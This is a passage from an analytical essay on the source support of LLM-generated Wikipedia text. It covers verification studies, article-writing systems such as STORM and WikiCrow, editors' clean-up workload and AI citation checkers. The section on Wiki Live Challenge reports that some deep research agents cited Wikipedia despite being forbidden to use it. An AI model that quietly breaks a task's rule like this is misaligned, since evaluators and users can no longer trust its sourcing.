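If one unsupported claim is enough to fail an article, more than two thirds of articles could fail even if 95% of claims were supported. Results for chatbots also depend on whether whole answers or single statements are counted. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that between 50% and 90% of whole answers from seven LLMs lacked full support, as did about 30% of single statements from GPT-4o with web search.

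The effect also makes human text look worse when someone counts whole sentences. The researcher on Wikimedia Phabricator found that the first fifty claims had an average of 4.5 separate components each. If each component had a 26.5% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, about 75% of such sentences would contain an unsupported detail. The true share must be lower because failures cluster. For example, a source on the wrong subject supports none of the sentence.

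For these reasons, the most telling result in Wiki Education's review is that nearly every cited sentence failed verification in most of the flagged articles. If the articles were of similar length, close to half of all the cited sentences in the sample must have failed, even if "most" means only slightly more than half. But this result is the staff's summary of a month's work, not a count of sentences.

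Different checkers also reach different results on the same text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a tool that answers questions from Reddit posts. One automatic checker found 28.8% unsupported and another found 11.0%. A human checker is likely to be more lenient than a program about small details. When the Foundation's researcher tried an LLM as a checker, the LLM did not rate one sentence as fully supported, apparently because the source did not establish that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American. Wiki Education's staff would probably have accepted the sentence.

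Most of Wiki Education's participants are new to Wikipedia, and many are students completing an assignment, while most of the biographies in Walden and colleagues' sample have had years of attention from many editors. Newcomers also make mistakes without a chatbot, so some of the failures in the 178 articles may come from inexperience.

The check on Wikimedia Phabricator is the closest we have to a control group, since it concerns new editors and a person did the checking. The sources for about a fifth of the 51 sentences were inaccessible or in another language. Of the remaining sentences, roughly 31% had no adequate support and another 31% had partial support, often with only a minor detail missing. Even if every partly supported sentence counts as a failure, more than a third passed, whereas in most of Wiki Education's flagged articles almost none did. Some of the 51 sentences may have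 been generated, and if generated sentences fail more often, the true gap between human and generated text is larger. Fifty-one sentences are too few to measure that gap, but chatbot text pasted in by newcomers is probably less well supported than what newcomers write themselves.

Finally, Wiki Education's sample was selected by a detector, Pangram. It assesses only prose, not footnotes, but a student who thoroughly rewrote a draft is both less likely to have triggered it and more likely to have read the sources. One commenter on Hacker News asked whether many more articles might be generated, with only the worst ones detectable. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to assess how much generated text Pangram misses. The review is therefore good evidence about drafts that newcomers paste in with little editing, but weak evidence about those that a careful editor has reworked.

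Most of these objections do not defeat the argument at the start of this section, because its conclusion does not depend on comparing generated text with human writing. If a large share of the claims in pasted chatbot text lack support, someone should check that text, however badly people write. The comparison matters for a rule that applies only to generated text. If newcomers' own sentences lacked support just as often, editors would have to demand the same check of both to be consistent, or explain why only one needs it. Several commenters argued that a person can add unsupported claims much faster with a chatbot. That is a reason to treat generated text differently even at equal failure rates, though it depends on how much text people actually add.

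### What a fair comparison would need

Wiki Education already has much of the material needed to compare human and generated text. Researchers could pair each article its participants wrote before ChatGPT's launch with a flagged article of similar subject and length. Reviewers who did not know which was which would then open every source, including books, and classify each claim as supported, partly supported, supported by a different source in the article, or unsupported. If a quarter of human claims and half of generated claims failed verification, about 60 independent claims of each kind would be enough to detect the difference roughly four times out of five. Because claims in the same article tend to fail together, the researchers would have to draw them from several dozen articles.

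That design would still depend on the detector. An experiment could avoid this by randomly assigning volunteers to write on the same subjects with or without a chatbot. A third group could use a chatbot and then check every claim, to test the condition proposed in the argument.

Another way to avoid the detector is to track the failure rate over time. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) does this for scientific papers, counting references that match no known publication. It treats the rate from before LLMs as ordinary error, such as misprints and gaps in databases, and attributes only the later excess to LLMs. Researchers could similarly measure failed verification in new Wikipedia articles from each year since 2018. An automatic checker might be good enough for this, because the two checkers in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* disagreed about the overall rate but agreed that answers about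 finance were the worst.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have compared how well sources support pasted chatbot text and human text on Wikipedia. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, found that articles flagged by detectors were typically of lower quality, but this is not a measure of source support. Developers of specialised writing systems, which newcomers seldom use, have tested their output against human articles, but these tests sometimes leave out the human articles when measuring source support. *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (2025) reports how well citations support machine-written articles but omits the human ones because some of their links no longer worked.

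Grokipedia is an encyclopaedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its own LLM. Whether its footnotes support its sentences is "an open area of research", according to *What did Elon change?* (2025). Two other studies of Grokipedia do not answer the question. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compares matched Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles by the kinds of sources they cite and the number of citations per thousand words. *LLMpedia* (2026) checks Grokipedia's claims against Wikipedia and the web, and could not settle 19.1% of them from Wikipedia.

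A group from Princeton, the University of Mississippi and Wiki Education seems most likely to provide an answer. The group is studying how chatbots have changed the work of Wiki Education's students. In January 2026 Wiki Education said the group was looking for ways to measure the effect on article quality. The results Wiki Education had shared by July concerned how often Pangram flagged the students' work.

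## Systems built to write encyclopaedia articles and how they perform

Many of the articles in Wiki Education's review were probably chatbot drafts that newcomers had pasted in. Researchers have built more thorough systems that run dozens of searches, plan the article before writing it and cite sources as they go. The best technical argument for generated text relies on these systems. If one of them supports its statements at least as well as existing articles do, the failures of pasted chatbot text are a reason to demand better tools, but not to refuse generated text altogether.

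### How STORM writes an article

Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, describe STORM, a system they built at Stanford University with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Earlier systems generally needed someone to supply the sources or an outline, but STORM needs only a topic. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, it would work as follows:

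1. An LLM lists related topics, and STORM fetches the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. From these the LLM proposes five perspectives on the subject. An event planner, for instance, would want to know about transport and the budget. STORM adds a sixth perspective for basic facts.
2. For each perspective, the LLM plays both sides of an interview. As the writer, it asks a question. As the expert, it turns the question into web searches, and STORM discards results from sites that Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources would exclude. The LLM answers from the remaining pages, then asks a follow-up question. Each interview has at most five rounds.
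3. The LLM drafts an outline from memory and revises it in light of the interviews.
4. For each section, STORM selects the collected sources closest in meaning to the headings, and the LLM writes the section with citations.
5. The LLM removes repetition between sections and writes an introduction.

STORM collected about 100 different sources per article with the interviews, but only about 40 when the LLM had to write the same number of questions before seeing any answers.

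STORM has no final step that checks each sentence against its source and removes those the source doesn't support. According to *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which used STORM as a baseline, the section-writing step draws on what the model learned in training as well as on the retrieved documents.

Shao and colleagues used a small LLM to check the citations, and it rated about 85% of sentences as supported. The rest mostly contained bad inferences and inaccurate paraphrases rather than invented claims.

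Ten experienced Wikipedia editors then compared STORM's articles on 20 topics with those of a simpler system that also searched the web and followed an outline. They preferred STORM's article in 26 of 40 comparisons and found its articles better organised. For verifiability, they gave STORM 3.80 out of 7 and the simpler system 3.85, so STORM's extra research had not made its articles more verifiable. The editors often complained that STORM linked facts that its sources did not link, which Wikipedia's original research policy forbids as synthesis. Seven of the ten also found the prose "emotional" or "unneutral", a tone it had picked up from web pages.

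All ten editors nevertheless agreed that STORM would help them prepare to write, and eight thought it would help them edit an article on a new topic. This is good evidence for using STORM as a research assistant. But the editors also said its articles were less informative than the real Wikipedia pages, which weighs against publishing them.

### WikiCrow's gene articles

The result most favourable to generated text comes from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) presents two systems. PaperQA2 answers questions using scientific papers, and WikiCrow uses PaperQA2 to write articles about human genes. For each gene, PaperQA2 writes sections on structure, function, interactions and clinical significance, and another LLM then writes an overview.

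PaperQA2 filters its evidence more strictly than STORM does. It searches for papers and can follow their citations to find more. An LLM then reads the most promising passages one at a time, summarises what each contributes to the question and scores its relevance out of ten. The model that writes the answer receives only the best summaries, usually 15 at most, and is instructed to reply "I cannot answer" if these are not enough. Without the summarising step, PaperQA2 answered significantly fewer test questions correctly.

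Skarlinski and colleagues compared WikiCrow with Wikipedia on human genes that code for proteins. Of the 19,255 such genes, 3,639 had a Wikipedia article that was more than a stub. The researchers sampled 300 of these and drew 500 statements from the articles, covering 240 genes. They then paired each statement with one from WikiCrow's own article on the same gene. A statement could be several sentences long.

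The researchers put all the references into one format to hide where each statement came from, and four outside experts graded 375 of the statements against the cited sources. If one sentence failed, the whole statement failed. A true sentence also failed if its source did not contain the information, unless a biology undergraduate could be expected to know it. After the researchers excluded 35 statements that the experts could not fairly grade, for example because a source was inaccessible, the results were:

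| Grade | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

A gap this large in unsupported statements would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0075). Wikipedia's 24.9% is close to the 26.5% that Walden and colleagues found in biographies, although they used a different method.

The grading rules may have favoured WikiCrow slightly, because it cites papers, while a link to a database counted as a failure if the reader would have to search the database and work out the answer. But this cannot explain most of the gap. Of the failed statements, 26 of Wikipedia's and 12 of WikiCrow's contradicted their sources or went beyond them. Problems with the choice of source, including links to databases, accounted for 16 of Wikipedia's failures and 10 of WikiCrow's.

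The choice of genes is a more serious limitation. Genes that already have a proper article are probably among the better studied, and the comparison did not cover the other 15,600, for which new articles would be most useful. Genes are also a convenient subject, because most of what an encyclopaedia should include about them is in scientific papers. An article on a village or a minor politician may depend on local newspapers and out-of-print books. Finally, the experts graded statements one by one, so they could not judge whether an article was complete or balanced.

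Even at WikiCrow's failure rate, an article with 20 statements would contain two or three unsupported ones on average, so an editor who wants every statement supported would still have to check each one. But Wikipedia already publishes gene articles with nearly twice that failure rate. Its editors would need a reason besides poor sourcing to reject WikiCrow's articles, such as doubts about whether the result holds for other subjects.

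### Newer systems against Wikipedia's Good Articles

In 2025 and 2026, researchers turned to "deep research" agents, LLM systems that search the web repeatedly and write a long report with citations. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents against 100 Wikipedia articles with Good Article status, which Wikipedia grants after a reviewer checks an article against a list of criteria. All 100 dated from March 2025 or later, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each agent had to write about the same subjects without reading Wikipedia.

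Gemini 2.5 Pro judged writing quality by comparing each generated article with the corresponding Wikipedia article on 39 criteria from Wikipedia's guidelines, and it had to choose the better article on each. A second LLM measured how many of the Wikipedia article's facts appeared in the generated article, and how many of the generated article's statements were fully supported by the web pages it cited.

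| System | Writing criteria won | Wikipedia's facts covered | Statements supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 58.3% | 28.8% | 67.0% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 53.6% | 21.0% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 35.2% | 30.8% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 31.1% | 25.1% | 57.4% |
| Grok Deep Search | 28.4% | 20.7% | 60.6% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 27.4% | 29.2% | 28.3% |

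A writing score above 50% means that the judge preferred the generated article on most criteria. Two systems therefore beat the Good Articles on writing, although their sources didn't fully support about a third of their statements. The true share of unsupported statements may be lower, because a statement also failed if its source was behind a paywall or its footnote was in the wrong place. Only about 4% of Gemini 3 Pro's statements contradicted their source. In most of the other failures, the source presumably didn't contain the information.

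Two good articles on one subject can include different facts, so low coverage is not always a fault. But on parasitic ants, every system gave the general definitions and missed precise figures such as gene counts. Wang and colleagues also found a moderate correlation (0.48) between performance and an article's page views. They suggest that popular subjects are easier to research on the web. If so, these agents will do worst on the obscure subjects that Wikipedia is most likely to lack.

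Some agents also cited Wikipedia despite the ban on using it. About 34% of Perplexity's statements and 23% of Gemini 3 Pro's cited the Wikipedia article their output was being compared with, and an editor could not use those citations on Wikipedia.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. Its results, published in October, cover 16 agents on 144 research tasks. The researchers began with 48 Wikipedia articles and followed links up to three steps away. They turned each link into a question about whether a report explained how the two subjects were related, which gave about 300 questions per task. The agents saw only the task. The final score combines the range of topics a report covers (breadth) with how far it follows each one (depth). Claude Opus 5 came first with 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 (51.0%), o3 Deep Research (49.5%), Qwen3.8 Max (47.9%) and GPT-5.6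 Sol (47.8%).

The missing 43% in Claude Opus 5's score reflects omissions, not errors, and no agent could have known which 300 connections the researchers had chosen. These scores also do not measure whether the citations support the text.

Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's performance depends heavily on the system around it. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% in a framework the researchers built, which had a set research procedure and a fixed copy of Wikipedia to search. Some of the gain may be artificial, since the questions also came from Wikipedia.

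More research can even make citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied how many searches and other tool calls two models could make before writing a report. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models confuse their sources when they have too many. PaperQA2's filtering step may protect against this, since the writing model receives only a few short summaries. Editors should therefore not treat a large number of consulted pages as a sign of better sourcing.

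### What similarity scores and LLM graders miss

Much of the older research on generating Wikipedia articles did not measure whether sources supported the generated text. For their review, Reeves and Simperl collected 4,909 search results, more than half of them duplicates, and kept 51 peer-reviewed studies from 2014 onwards that had built and tested a system. No system produced every part of an article. In 29 studies the system generated text for article sections, and in others it produced summaries, links, image captions or infoboxes, the panels of key facts beside many articles.

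Besides Wikipedia itself, the systems drew on sources such as Wikidata and the open web. Studies that used web pages often did not specifically check whether Wikipedia would accept those pages as sources. Most of these systems are older than today's chatbots, and Reeves and Simperl say they could not assess the role of tools like ChatGPT.

Researchers seldom asked Wikipedia's editors to judge the quality of the output. They used automatic measures in 44 studies, and in 10 they asked people who were not recruited as editors, such as students or paid online workers. Experienced or active editors judged the results in only four studies, three of which belonged to one line of research. In another seven studies, researchers put generated text on Wikipedia and watched what happened to it. This is the most realistic test, but text can survive on a rarely visited page because nobody has read it.

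Many of the automatic measures compare the wording of a generated text with that of an existing one. The simplest version of ROUGE, a common measure, counts the words they share. Suppose the Wikipedia article on Autaugaville contains the first of these sentences and a system writes the second:

> The cotton mill opened in 1849 and burned down in 1853.
>
> The cotton mill opened in 1853 and burned down in 1849.

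The second sentence is absurd, but it gets a perfect score because it contains the same words. Versions of ROUGE that consider word order would give it a slightly lower score, and an accurate paraphrase a much lower one. A copy of the whole article without its footnotes would also get a perfect score, although it would fail Wikipedia's verifiability policy.

*LLMpedia* is an experimental collection of more than a million articles that LLMs wrote from memory. On 1,000 heavily edited subjects, its articles were about half as similar to Wikipedia's as Grokipedia's were, but more of LLMpedia's claims proved accurate.

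A general grade from an LLM can be just as misleading. In the STORM study, an LLM grader gave STORM's articles 4.88 out of 5 for coverage and gave 4.16 to articles that an LLM had written without searching. But STORM's articles contained only 14% of the names in the corresponding Wikipedia articles, and those written without searching contained 5%. The human editors rated STORM lower, at 4.00 out of 7.

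LLM judges have also shown a bias towards longer answers and their own output in research cited by Onweller and colleagues. Such bias could have affected *Wiki Live Challenge*, where a Gemini model was the judge and another Gemini model came first, though GPT-5 was a close second. The judge agreed with people on 84% of the 390 comparisons that they also made by hand. That is some reassurance about its judgements of prose, neutrality and breadth, but people cannot assess verifiability either if they compare two articles without opening the sources.

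LLM graders are more useful when they check one claim against the page it cites, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Onweller and colleagues. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) also pairs each question with a map of the evidence for its answer, so that graders can assess both whether a report's conclusion is correct and whether it follows from the report's evidence. Such a test could catch the unsupported connections that Wikipedia's editors found in STORM's articles.

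### From the laboratory to an open site

WikiCrow is strong evidence that software can write well-sourced encyclopaedia text, at least about well-studied genes. But its developers, Skarlinski and colleagues, chose the subjects, the models and every setting. On Wikipedia, anonymous contributors would make those choices, and a reviewer would see only the finished article. The developers expect GPT-4 to invent facts at a high rate if someone simply asks it for a Wikipedia article. A contributor could submit such an article and claim it came from a careful research system, and the reviewer could not easily check that claim.

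Even an honest contributor might not be able to reproduce the tested system. The free version of PaperQA2 released with the study lacked the tool for following citations and could search only papers stored on the user's own computer. FutureHouse's own version could search for papers online and retrieve many of them in full, partly through arrangements with publishers. Someone who ran the free version with a handful of papers would be using a weaker system than the one tested, although both are called PaperQA2.

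The tests also assumed that the user wanted an accurate article. A company that wants a flattering page about itself could choose the sources, run the system repeatedly and keep the version it liked best. The result might be an advertisement even if every footnote were correct. Shao and colleagues warn that STORM can pick up promotional material from the web even when nobody intends it.

Wikipedia could avoid some of these problems by treating such a system like a bot. A named operator would apply to use one fixed version on one kind of subject, and volunteer editors would check a random sample of its statements before deciding whether to approve it. The WikiCrow study is a good model for such a trial, but it also shows how expensive checking can be. WikiCrow took about eight minutes and $4.48 to write an article, while FutureHouse paid its experts at least $10 to grade a single statement.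 *LLMpedia*'s public audit covers only 2,010 subjects because checking every claim in its million articles was too expensive, even with software.

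## Whether generated drafts save or cost editors time

The main practical argument for generated drafts is that Wikipedia has too few people for the work. Reeves and Simperl cite research which found that more than half of Wikipedia's articles never improved in quality. Experienced editors often spend much of their time on administration and quality control, which leaves little for writing. According to this argument, if software can produce a first draft in minutes, an editor can work on several articles in the day that one would have taken.

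Critics reply that LLMs reduce the work of drafting but not of checking, which often falls to someone other than the drafter. The research that Reeves and Simperl cite supports this reply at least as well as it supports the original argument. If experienced editors have no time to write because they are reviewing other people's work, extra drafts will make the shortage of time worse. The community has responded to this shortage by limiting the creation of new articles, which suggests that editors see review as the bottleneck.

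### What a checked draft costs

Suppose a draft makes *c* claims with citations, and an editor needs *t* minutes to check each one. A share *f* of the claims fails, and each failure takes another *m* minutes to mend, whether by finding a better source or by rewriting the sentence. A responsible draft then costs:

> c(t + fm) minutes

The figures that follow are illustrative, because nobody seems to have timed this work on Wikipedia. With 40 claims, six minutes per check and 15 minutes per repair, the draft costs 5 hours if 10% of claims fail and 11 hours if 70% fail. If the same editor could write the article by hand in 8 hours, the break-even point is a failure rate of 40%:

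> 40 × (6 + 0.4 × 15) = 480 minutes = 8 hours

Some of the failure rates in the earlier tests are above that point and some below. The studies counted different units, from single claims to whole sentences, so the hours are rough estimates.

| Text | Share that failed | Hours to check and mend 40 claims |
|---|---|---|
| WikiCrow's gene articles | 17% | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 33% | 7.3 |
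| Leading LLMs with web search (Onweller and colleagues) | 23% to 61% | 6.3 to 10.1 |
| Pasted drafts in which nearly every cited sentence failed | 95% (assumed) | 13.5 |

Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that newer models make things up less often but that the problem is still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Even if he is right, a draft could still save time. A system that gets a third of its claims wrong produces very poor encyclopaedia articles, but on these figures an editor who checks all its work still finishes slightly sooner than one who writes by hand.

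The result depends even more on how long a check takes. At 12 minutes per claim, checking alone uses up the 8 hours, so the draft saves nothing even if every claim is correct. Checking a source that exists only in a library could easily take longer. At three minutes per claim, the break-even failure rate rises to 60%. Oliver Wunsch said at Wiki Education's September panel that chatbots favour free web pages over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship. This tends to keep checks short, but it also makes for a worse article.

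The 8-hour figure is for a writer who works from the sources and so checks each sentence while writing it. Many Wikipedia articles don't meet that standard. If about a quarter of a human-written article's claims lack support, as in the biographies that Walden and colleagues studied, checking and fixing it would take nearly 7 more hours by the same formula. That brings the total to almost 15 hours, more than for the worst draft in the table. Generated drafts therefore compare well with careless writing that someone has to fix later, but much less well with careful writing.

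However, the formula counts only the claims in the draft. It leaves out the reading an editor needs to do to notice a missing controversy or a lopsided account. Someone who knows the literature can spot these problems quickly, but a newcomer may have to read as much as if they were writing the article themselves.

### When the drafter skips the check

Now suppose that a contributor spends ten minutes on a prompt and pastes in the result without opening any of the sources. This saves the contributor nearly 8 hours compared with writing the article by hand. If 70% of the claims fail, somebody else has to spend 11 hours correcting the article, so the volunteers as a group lose about 3 hours. If only 10% fail, the group saves almost 3 hours, but a reviewer who never asked for the article has to do 5 hours of work.

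Reviewers can spend less time on bad drafts by checking a random sample of citations. Checking three takes 18 minutes. If 70% of claims fail, independently of one another, the chance that all three pass is below 3%, so the reviewer can almost always reject the draft without reading further. If only 10% fail, all three pass 73% of the time. Checking ten takes an hour, and all ten still pass 35% of the time. As models improve, reviewers will therefore need longer to find the errors that remain.

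Sampling also fails to keep up with volume. At ten minutes each, a contributor could paste in 48 drafts in the time it takes to write one article by hand, and reviewers would need more than 14 hours to open three citations in each. A reviewer should sample handwritten articles too, but their authors cannot produce 48 in a day. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, gives an extreme example of a warning sign: five articles of several thousand words each in five minutes. (The example comes from Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a summary of an interview that software wrote and published without a person reading it first.)

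The people who gain most from easy drafting may also have the least reason to check the drafts. Sage Ross pointed out at the September panel that promoters of a product or cause once had to put effort into imitating Wikipedia's neutral tone. An LLM now does this for them at a much larger scale. Chatbots also pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, so even obscure articles are now worth manipulating.

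Telling people to check generated text is not enough to spare other editors work. The Open Knowledge Association, which pays people to translate Wikipedia articles, suggested that they paste an article's introduction into Gemini or ChatGPT to improve its readability. Its instructions, quoted in 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles*, warned them not to change the content "unless you have checked that what Gemini says is correct". Other editors still had to find and discuss the errors that AI translations had introduced.

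### What editors report about the load

WikiProject AI Cleanup began in 2023, after a few editors noticed articles with the same unnatural prose and reproduced the style with ChatGPT. They listed the model's favourite phrases and searched for them to find more examples, as Lebleu says in 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. The project's guide now describes a longer procedure, which 林 summarises. A volunteer checks the citation behind a suspicious sentence, the article's first version and the same author's other recent additions, and can use WikiBlame to help find out who added a passage. The volunteer should then talk to that editor, and can take cases too large for one person to a public noticeboard. Of these steps, the formula above includes only the citation check, so a real clean-up probably takes more time than the formula predicts.

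Editors have complained about the workload for at least two years. *How AI-generated content is upping the workload for Wikipedia editors*, which draws on Lebleu's account, describes volunteers spending more and more time removing AI filler on top of their usual work on bad human edits. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* quotes from an August 2025 debate among English Wikipedia's editors over faster deletion of generated articles. One reviewer described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", and another said that the "lies and fake references" in them took "an incredible amount of experienced editor time to clean up". The editors adopted the rule, and a comment in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* explains that if people can generate bogus content quickly, volunteers need a way to delete it just as quickly.

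Faster deletion evidently did not solve the problem. Editors restricted LLM-written text in March 2026, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation for the restriction, that "more and more administrative reports" concerned LLMs and editors "were being overwhelmed".

Generated text can also take up the time of editors who don't use chatbots. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, told the September panel that some of the AI flags on her students' work came from generated text that was already in the articles they were editing. Somebody had to work out where the text had come from before the students could be cleared.

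These accounts are consistent, but many come from people who were arguing for stricter rules, and none includes a count of hours. The closest to a measurement is Wiki Education's review, which occupied about half its staff for a month. The only figure for the clean-up backlog is a vague one from *Wikipedia tightens rules to combat AI generated errors*, which reports that "hundreds" of articles carry a label warning of possible LLM text. That is a tiny share of the 7 million English articles, though it includes only those that someone noticed and labelled. If the number is 500, and 70% of their claims fail, repairing them all would take 5,500 hours on the illustrative figures, while opening three citations in each would take 150. Editors who care mostly about their own time therefore have a strong reason to delete, even when some of the text could be saved.

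No published figures seem to separate generated submissions from the rest of the queue of new drafts. Drafts already waited up to three months in 2018, so a long queue today would not prove that chatbots are the cause. The Wikimedia Foundation could test whether generated drafts take longer to review by comparing the time reviewers spend on drafts that a detector flags with the time they spend on the others.

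The Foundation has tried to return a little of the work to contributors who submit generated drafts. According to 林, since 24 September 2026 the visual editor on English Wikipedia has recognised some long passages pasted from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek and asked the contributor to remove them or give a reason for keeping them. The feature relies on information about origin carried in the pasted text, so it misses text without that information. It also cannot tell whether a source supports a claim.

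### Using AI to check articles instead of writing them

The same technology could reduce reviewers' work if they used it to look for errors. The best-documented example is SIDE, which was described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2023.

*Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes the two parts of the SIDE system. The first turns a claim and its context into search queries and retrieves passages from a stored copy of 134 million web pages. The second compares the claim with each passage and with the source Wikipedia already cites, and scores how well each supports the claim. If a retrieved page scores higher than the existing source, SIDE suggests it as a replacement.

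Petroni and colleagues had few examples of bad citations to train on, so they rewarded the second part for ranking the sources that editors had chosen above the pages the search retrieved. They used millions of citations from ordinary articles for this and kept the featured articles, which have Wikipedia's highest quality rating, for testing. (University of Edinburgh's page on SIDE has this the wrong way round.)

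A test of whether SIDE could detect failed verification used a mixture of citations that editors had tagged as failing and citations from featured articles. At a strict setting, about 90% of the citations SIDE picked out were tagged failures, but it found only 15% of all the tagged failures. The test may also have been fairly easy. Many of the tagged citations linked to general pages, such as a newspaper's home page, and a crude method that checked only how specific the web address was did surprisingly well. Chatbots usually cite a specific page on the right topic, so their failures would probably be harder for SIDE to detect.

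Among the 10% of citations that SIDE rated worst, paid annotators preferred its suggested source 70% of the time. They often disagreed with one another, scoring only 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators saw only one passage from each source. When the researchers re-examined 136 citations in which the annotators had found no evidence, about 30% fully supported the claim.

In a separate trial, 43 Wikipedia users made 106 judgements about claims whose citations SIDE had flagged as weak, this time with access to the full sources. They chose the existing citation in 16% of cases, SIDE's in 26%, and neither in roughly 39%. SIDE was better at finding doubtful citations than at replacing them. It also worked only in English and could check only web pages, not books.

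*AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) describes a month-long test that began in October 2025. Bayer, an editor since 2003, asked ChatGPT with web search to find at least one error in each day's featured article on Wikipedia's main page. He checked every report himself and wrote his own corrections. In 28 of the 31 articles, he confirmed at least one reported error. Of the 56 reports, he judged 38 valid and 13 wrong, and the other five were inconclusive or did not really concern an error. He corrected 35 errors.

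Some of the errors were old, including a wrong date for the end of a Confederate politician's term that had been in the article for almost 13 years. Another error was a week old. A copy editor had apparently misread "foul shots" as "four" and given a snooker player four snookers to make up. ChatGPT also raised false alarms. It flagged the sales figure for the video game *Terraria* as unsupported because the cited news story was about another game, but the story did give the figure in passing. An editor who trusted the report would have removed a sound citation.

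Other editors objected to Bayer's headline because he had tested only 31 of 6,821 featured articles. The sample was not random, since the main page favours variety and recently promoted articles. Even if it had been, 28 out of 31 would be compatible with a true share from about 75% to 97%. One editor disputed a reported error about the fourpence coin and complained that Bayer's correction had added a doubt not in the source. Another, Hog Farm, showed that one of ChatGPT's false claims contradicted a printed history, and called the tool useless for anything that requires reading a book. Hog Farm also doubted that most people would check the reports as carefully as Bayer had.

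That last objection concerns the users more than the tool, and it also applies to generated drafts. The experiment did succeed in directing an expert's attention. Bayer examined about 1.5 reports for each valid error. If one fact in 30 were wrong, an editor who opened sources at random would need about 30 checks to find an error. Bayer's checks took longer than the six minutes assumed above, since he often had to learn the subject first, but probably not 20 times longer.

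Neither result is enough for a reviewer to conclude that a draft is safe. A tool that looks for faults in millions of existing articles can miss most of them and still be useful, as long as its warnings are usually right. But to clear a new draft, it has to catch nearly all the unsupported claims. Bayer did not measure how many errors ChatGPT missed, and SIDE missed 85% of the failures at its strict setting.

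Newer source-checking tools also make mistakes. A volunteer has built an AI checker that looks for citations that don't support their claims, but Lebleu says it still gets some wrong, according to 林. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025) reports that when Wales tried using ChatGPT to review a draft, it recommended citing sources that did not exist. But ChatGPT is a general chatbot, and advising on a whole draft is harder than comparing one sentence with one page.

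### Whether AI checkers make generated drafts worthwhile

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* reports a November 2026 test in which AI systems, used as checkers, rejected 81% of the wrong claims and 25% of the correct ones. These rates can go into the formula. Suppose an editor runs such a checker on the 40-claim draft and opens only the sources of the claims it rejects. The other assumptions stay the same, and the checker's running time counts as zero.

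| Claims that fail | Hours if the editor checks all 40 | Hours if the editor checks only flagged claims | Unsupported claims left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 8.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 70% | 11.0 | 8.2 | 5.4 |

The break-even failure rate rises from 40% to about 68%, so for an honest drafter even a fairly mediocre checker would make most drafts worthwhile. The drawback is a few unsupported claims, but even in the worst row they make up 13% of the draft, about half the rate that Walden and colleagues found in existing biographies. Editors who insist on checking every claim would still refuse such a draft, and the verifiability policy would support them, but they would be holding it to a higher standard than most of the encyclopaedia meets.

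These error rates come from only 38 claims, all about scientific papers. The rates may be higher for village histories, and they don't cover books that the checker cannot open. A model that misread a source while writing may misread it the same way while checking.

The gain for reviewers is smaller. With these error rates, the checker would flag about 26 claims in a draft where 70% fail, so a reviewer could recognise a hopeless draft almost immediately. But it would flag about 12 in a draft where 10% fail and 10 in a flawless one. The reviewer has to open the sources to tell the last two apart, and that takes an hour or more for an article that took ten minutes to make. Until false alarms become much rarer, somebody who submits many fairly good drafts can still use up far more of other people's time than their own.

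A checker that compares claims with sources will also pass a claim backed by a worthless source. The French technology news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated, and more than 30,000 Wikipedia references lead to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). Detecting references to these sites is easier to automate, because software can compare web addresses with a list. Truong's *IA et faux médias* (2026) announces that Wikimédia France and Next are working together on a moderation tool for this purpose. Somebody still has to update the list as new sites appear.

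The easiest way to reduce reviewers' work may be to have drafters quote the source passage behind each claim. Wiki Education already asks this of participants who want to keep flagged text. If a reviewer can compare a sentence with a quoted passage in one minute instead of six, checking 40 claims takes 40 minutes instead of 4 hours. Drafters also have to open the sources to find the passages. Reviewers would still need to look up some of the quotations, since a chatbot can invent those too.

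## Using generated text to fill gaps in smaller languages

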